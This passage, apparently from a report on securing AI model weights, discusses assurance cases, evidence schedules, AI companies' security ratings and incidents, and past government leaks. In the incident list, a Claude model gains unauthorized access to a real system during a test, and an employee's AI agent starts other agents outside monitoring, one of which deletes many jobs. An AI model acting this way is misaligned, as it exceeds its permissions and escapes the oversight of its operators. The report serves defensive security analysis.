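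An assurance case can also mislead by looking thorough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A security case needs at least one reader whose job is to try to prove it wrong.

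### A schedule for a ten-year claim

No single test lasts ten years, so the operator has to keep renewing the evidence. The intervals below are judgments; no standard prescribes them.

| When | Evidence to collect | Result that should reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before weights arrive | Assurance case; hardware and shielding inspections; red-team test that starts with control of a server | Any route around the outbound cap |
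| Continuously | Attestation; "all OK" signals; entrance records kept by two organizations | A gap or mismatch that nobody can explain |
| Monthly | A planted theft; a timed guard drill | A missed theft, or guards slower than the case assumes |
| Quarterly | A count of every drive; seal inspections that include planted tampering | A missing drive, or inspectors who do no better than guessing |
| Yearly | Two new red teams with insider access; a mock armed attack; a hostile review of the assurance case | Last year's flaws still open, or two teams that find mostly different flaws |
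| Every three years | Outside certification; a review of whether the tests themselves are realistic | Assessors who disagree about the same facility |
| After a major change or discovery | New tests of every claim that the change affects | An assumption that no longer holds |

Over ten years, the monthly exercises add up to 120 planted thefts. If the staff caught all of them, they would probably miss no more than 2.5% of thefts like these. The site would still have only ten facility-years of its own operating history, so most of the evidence for long-term protection has to come from tests of individual defenses.

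The operator should decide in advance what it will do if a result casts doubt on the claim of long-term protection. For example, it could take the most valuable model offline until a new test succeeds. Managers who first discuss this after a failed test, with customers waiting, will be tempted to explain the failure away. Test reports should stay inside the protected zone because they describe the facility's weak points in detail.

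## The record of AI companies and other high-security sites

A new facility has no security record, so its operator has to learn from how well others have kept secrets. AI companies have held valuable weights for only a few years and disclose little about how they protect them. Governments have guarded secrets for much longer, and official inquiries have described some of their failures in detail.

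### OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither company fully reaches SL3.

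The press accounts don't identify the assessors or their methods, so the rating could be based on anything from a checklist to a long red-team exercise. It is still plausible, and it is close to Thiergart's May 2025 guess of between SL2 and SL3. If both judgments are right, the two companies have moved up by less than one level in 18 months, while their models have become much more attractive to thieves.

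Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic said stopping advanced state attackers needs more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Rosen warned that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

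Anthropic's own documents support the Financial Times account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's 2026 commentary on the company's report, explains that Anthropic's protections are aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can exploit new chains of software flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop these attackers.

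Anthropic lists ten controls, including a limit on outbound bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. It redacted caveats about six of them without disclosing which, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the bandwidth limit covers every link.

Anthropic has also narrowed what its security standard covers. According to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), the standard once explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it announced that it had put the standard into effect. It is better for a company to admit a limit than to promise security it can't provide, but complying with a standard means less when the company has just relaxed it.

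thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that these protections also cover an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry keep the risk from weight theft low even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. That recommendation goes well beyond what the company says it can do itself.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The default block is an improvement, but an attacker who controls the network settings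 could probably lift it, unlike a hardware cap on outbound traffic.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Anthropic called this a precaution and said no breach had prompted it. One reason was to better protect the weights from theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, and Amodei may extend the delay if the work isn't finished by January.

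In its October IPO filing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month for the same purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It is unclear whether this was the same delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay is good evidence that it takes the threat seriously, because leading companies are often only a few months apart. It is less clear how much Anthropic can improve its security in six weeks, since RAND expects the SL3 controls alone to take six to 12 months. Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many remain.

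### Other developers

OpenAI argued in May 2024 for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, and for stronger isolation of networks and data centers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had added fingerprint checks and blocked outbound connections by default.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) matches RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The recommendations are for the industry, and the framework doesn't give Google's own security level.

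In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That wording gives Meta a lot of discretion. xAI claims in its August 2025 framework that its security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state thief, which is roughly Anthropic's target too.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their best models, but they still have unreleased models and users' conversations to protect. In December 2024, more than a dozen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that cover data and infrastructure security in general terms. A month later, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek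 closed it quickly after Wiz reported it.

### Known losses at AI companies

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report a year later contains no evidence that Chinese hackers took either company's models.

Weights have leaked from people who received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted it on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The developers found out quickly because the leakers published the files, which a spy agency would not do.

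Companies have lost other secrets without telling the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and copied details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. TIME's *Exclusive Report* from April 2025 describes an attack on a top US technology company's AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property. TIME's sources were consultants who had heard of the attack while talking to officials and data center operators. They didn't name the company or say what was stolen, so outsiders can't check the story.

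Anthropic's recent incidents give some idea of how quickly a leading company notices trouble. None of them involved stolen weights.

- In April 2026 contractors at outside data-labeling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.
- In the same month a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real computer system during a test. Nobody noticed for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.
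- An employee's AI agent started other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

Anthropic reacted fast after learning of the stolen key, but the weeks and months before detection would have given a thief plenty of time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now has monitoring tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying model behavior and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Such tools could also help detect an AI model trying to copy weights sooner, though they would not necessarily catch a person doing so.

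### Five government failures

The table gives the approximate time from the start of each loss or intrusion until the owner found out.

| Case | Start | Time to discovery | How the owner found out | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugged typewriters at US missions in the Soviet Union | 1976 | 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays | Protection in transit; inspections |
| Intrusion at the Y-12 nuclear site | July 2012 | Same night | A guard met the intruders | Alarms, cameras and response |
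| Snowden's copying of NSA files | Mid-2012 | 11 months | Journalists | Control of administrators |
| Theft of the CIA's hacking tools | April 2016 | 11 months | WikiLeaks | Shared passwords; no monitoring |
| Teixeira's leak of military intelligence | Early 2022 | Over a year | Documents spreading online | Supervisors who didn't act |

Soviet agents hid bugs in 16 IBM typewriters, probably while the machines were in transit. Each bug sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and sent the keystrokes by radio in short bursts. The Soviets could switch the bugs off during inspections. In 1984 the NSA replaced the office equipment at the U.S. embassy in Moscow, shipped more than ten tons of it home and found the bugs with X-rays. Spies could use a similar transmitter to steal prompts from an AI facility.

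Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a key camera had been broken for about six months, that guards had responded poorly to alarms, and that some who heard the hammering mistook it for maintenance work. The site had all the layers of security a designer would ask for, but its managers and federal overseers had let them decay.

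Edward Snowden worked as a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii and had broad access as an administrator. According to a US House of Representatives committee, he began copying documents in bulk in July 2012. The NSA introduced a two-person rule for administrators only after newspapers published the documents.

The CIA's internal review of the theft of its hacking tools estimated that the thief took up to 34 terabytes of data, the size of 22 copies of Kimi K3. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on portable drives. The reviewers said that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept it secret, the CIA might still not have known about the loss. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer.

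Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents with an online chat group. Colleagues had seen him taking notes from classified material in 2022. Supervisors warned him but left his access in place. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

Three of the five cases involved insiders with legitimate access, and the owner's monitoring did not uncover the loss in any of those three. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google went unnoticed for 19 months.

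At an outbound cap of 507 kilobits per second, stealing a trillion-weight model takes only six months, so the delay in each of the four cases of stolen information would have left time to finish. At 25 kilobits per second, even a compressed copy takes 17 months, which is longer than the delays in the Snowden and CIA cases but shorter than the delay in Google's. An operator who relies on detecting a theft in progress should probably assume that detection takes at least two years.

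Breaking in may now take far less time than it did in these cases. Senator Mark Warner said on June 11, 2026, the NSA's director had described Anthropic's Mythos model breaking into "almost all" of the classified systems in its tests within hours, but no government agency has publicly confirmed the account, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

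### Successes and thefts that stay hidden

Nobody is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon from any country in about 80 years, though controls on these weapons have failed. In 2007 a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. Guards can detect a stolen warhead by counting, but a count would not reveal that a thief had copied a file, because the original stays in place.

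The clean record of the internet's root key is more informative than most such records because a thief would have to use the key to forge signatures that others might notice, whereas someone who stole model weights could run the model in private for years.

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War, kept its work secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, so Germany's ignorance did not show that the site was secure. About 10,000 people worked there, Germany never discovered that its main codes were broken, and the public learned the secret only in 1974. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union and did not confess to British investigators until 1964.

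The public record therefore makes theft look more or less common than it is, depending on how the unpublished cases are treated. Suppose 100 sites each guard a secret for ten years and 20 of them lose it. The owners discover half of the thefts, and half of those discoveries become public, which leaves five published cases. The failure rate appears to be 100% if only the published cases are studied, and 5% if every site without a published theft is counted as a success. Neither method can recover the true rate of 20%.

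The record is more useful for learning what goes wrong than how often it does. Broken cameras and shared passwords are worth checking for at any facility, even if they are rare. For example, the NSA had no two-person rule for administrators before the Snowden leaks, and an AI company can check for the same gap without knowing how many other agencies had it.

Published detection times are biased toward thefts that come to light quickly. Snowden, Teixeira and whoever gave the CIA's tools to WikiLeaks shared what they took, so their thefts were discovered fairly soon. Spies who report only to a foreign service can go undetected much longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001, when the FBI identified him with the help of a file it had bought from a former Russian intelligence officer.

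The typewriter bugs went undiscovered for about eight years. If someone had secretly copied a leading model in 2023 and the theft took as long to discover, the model's owner would find out in 2031.
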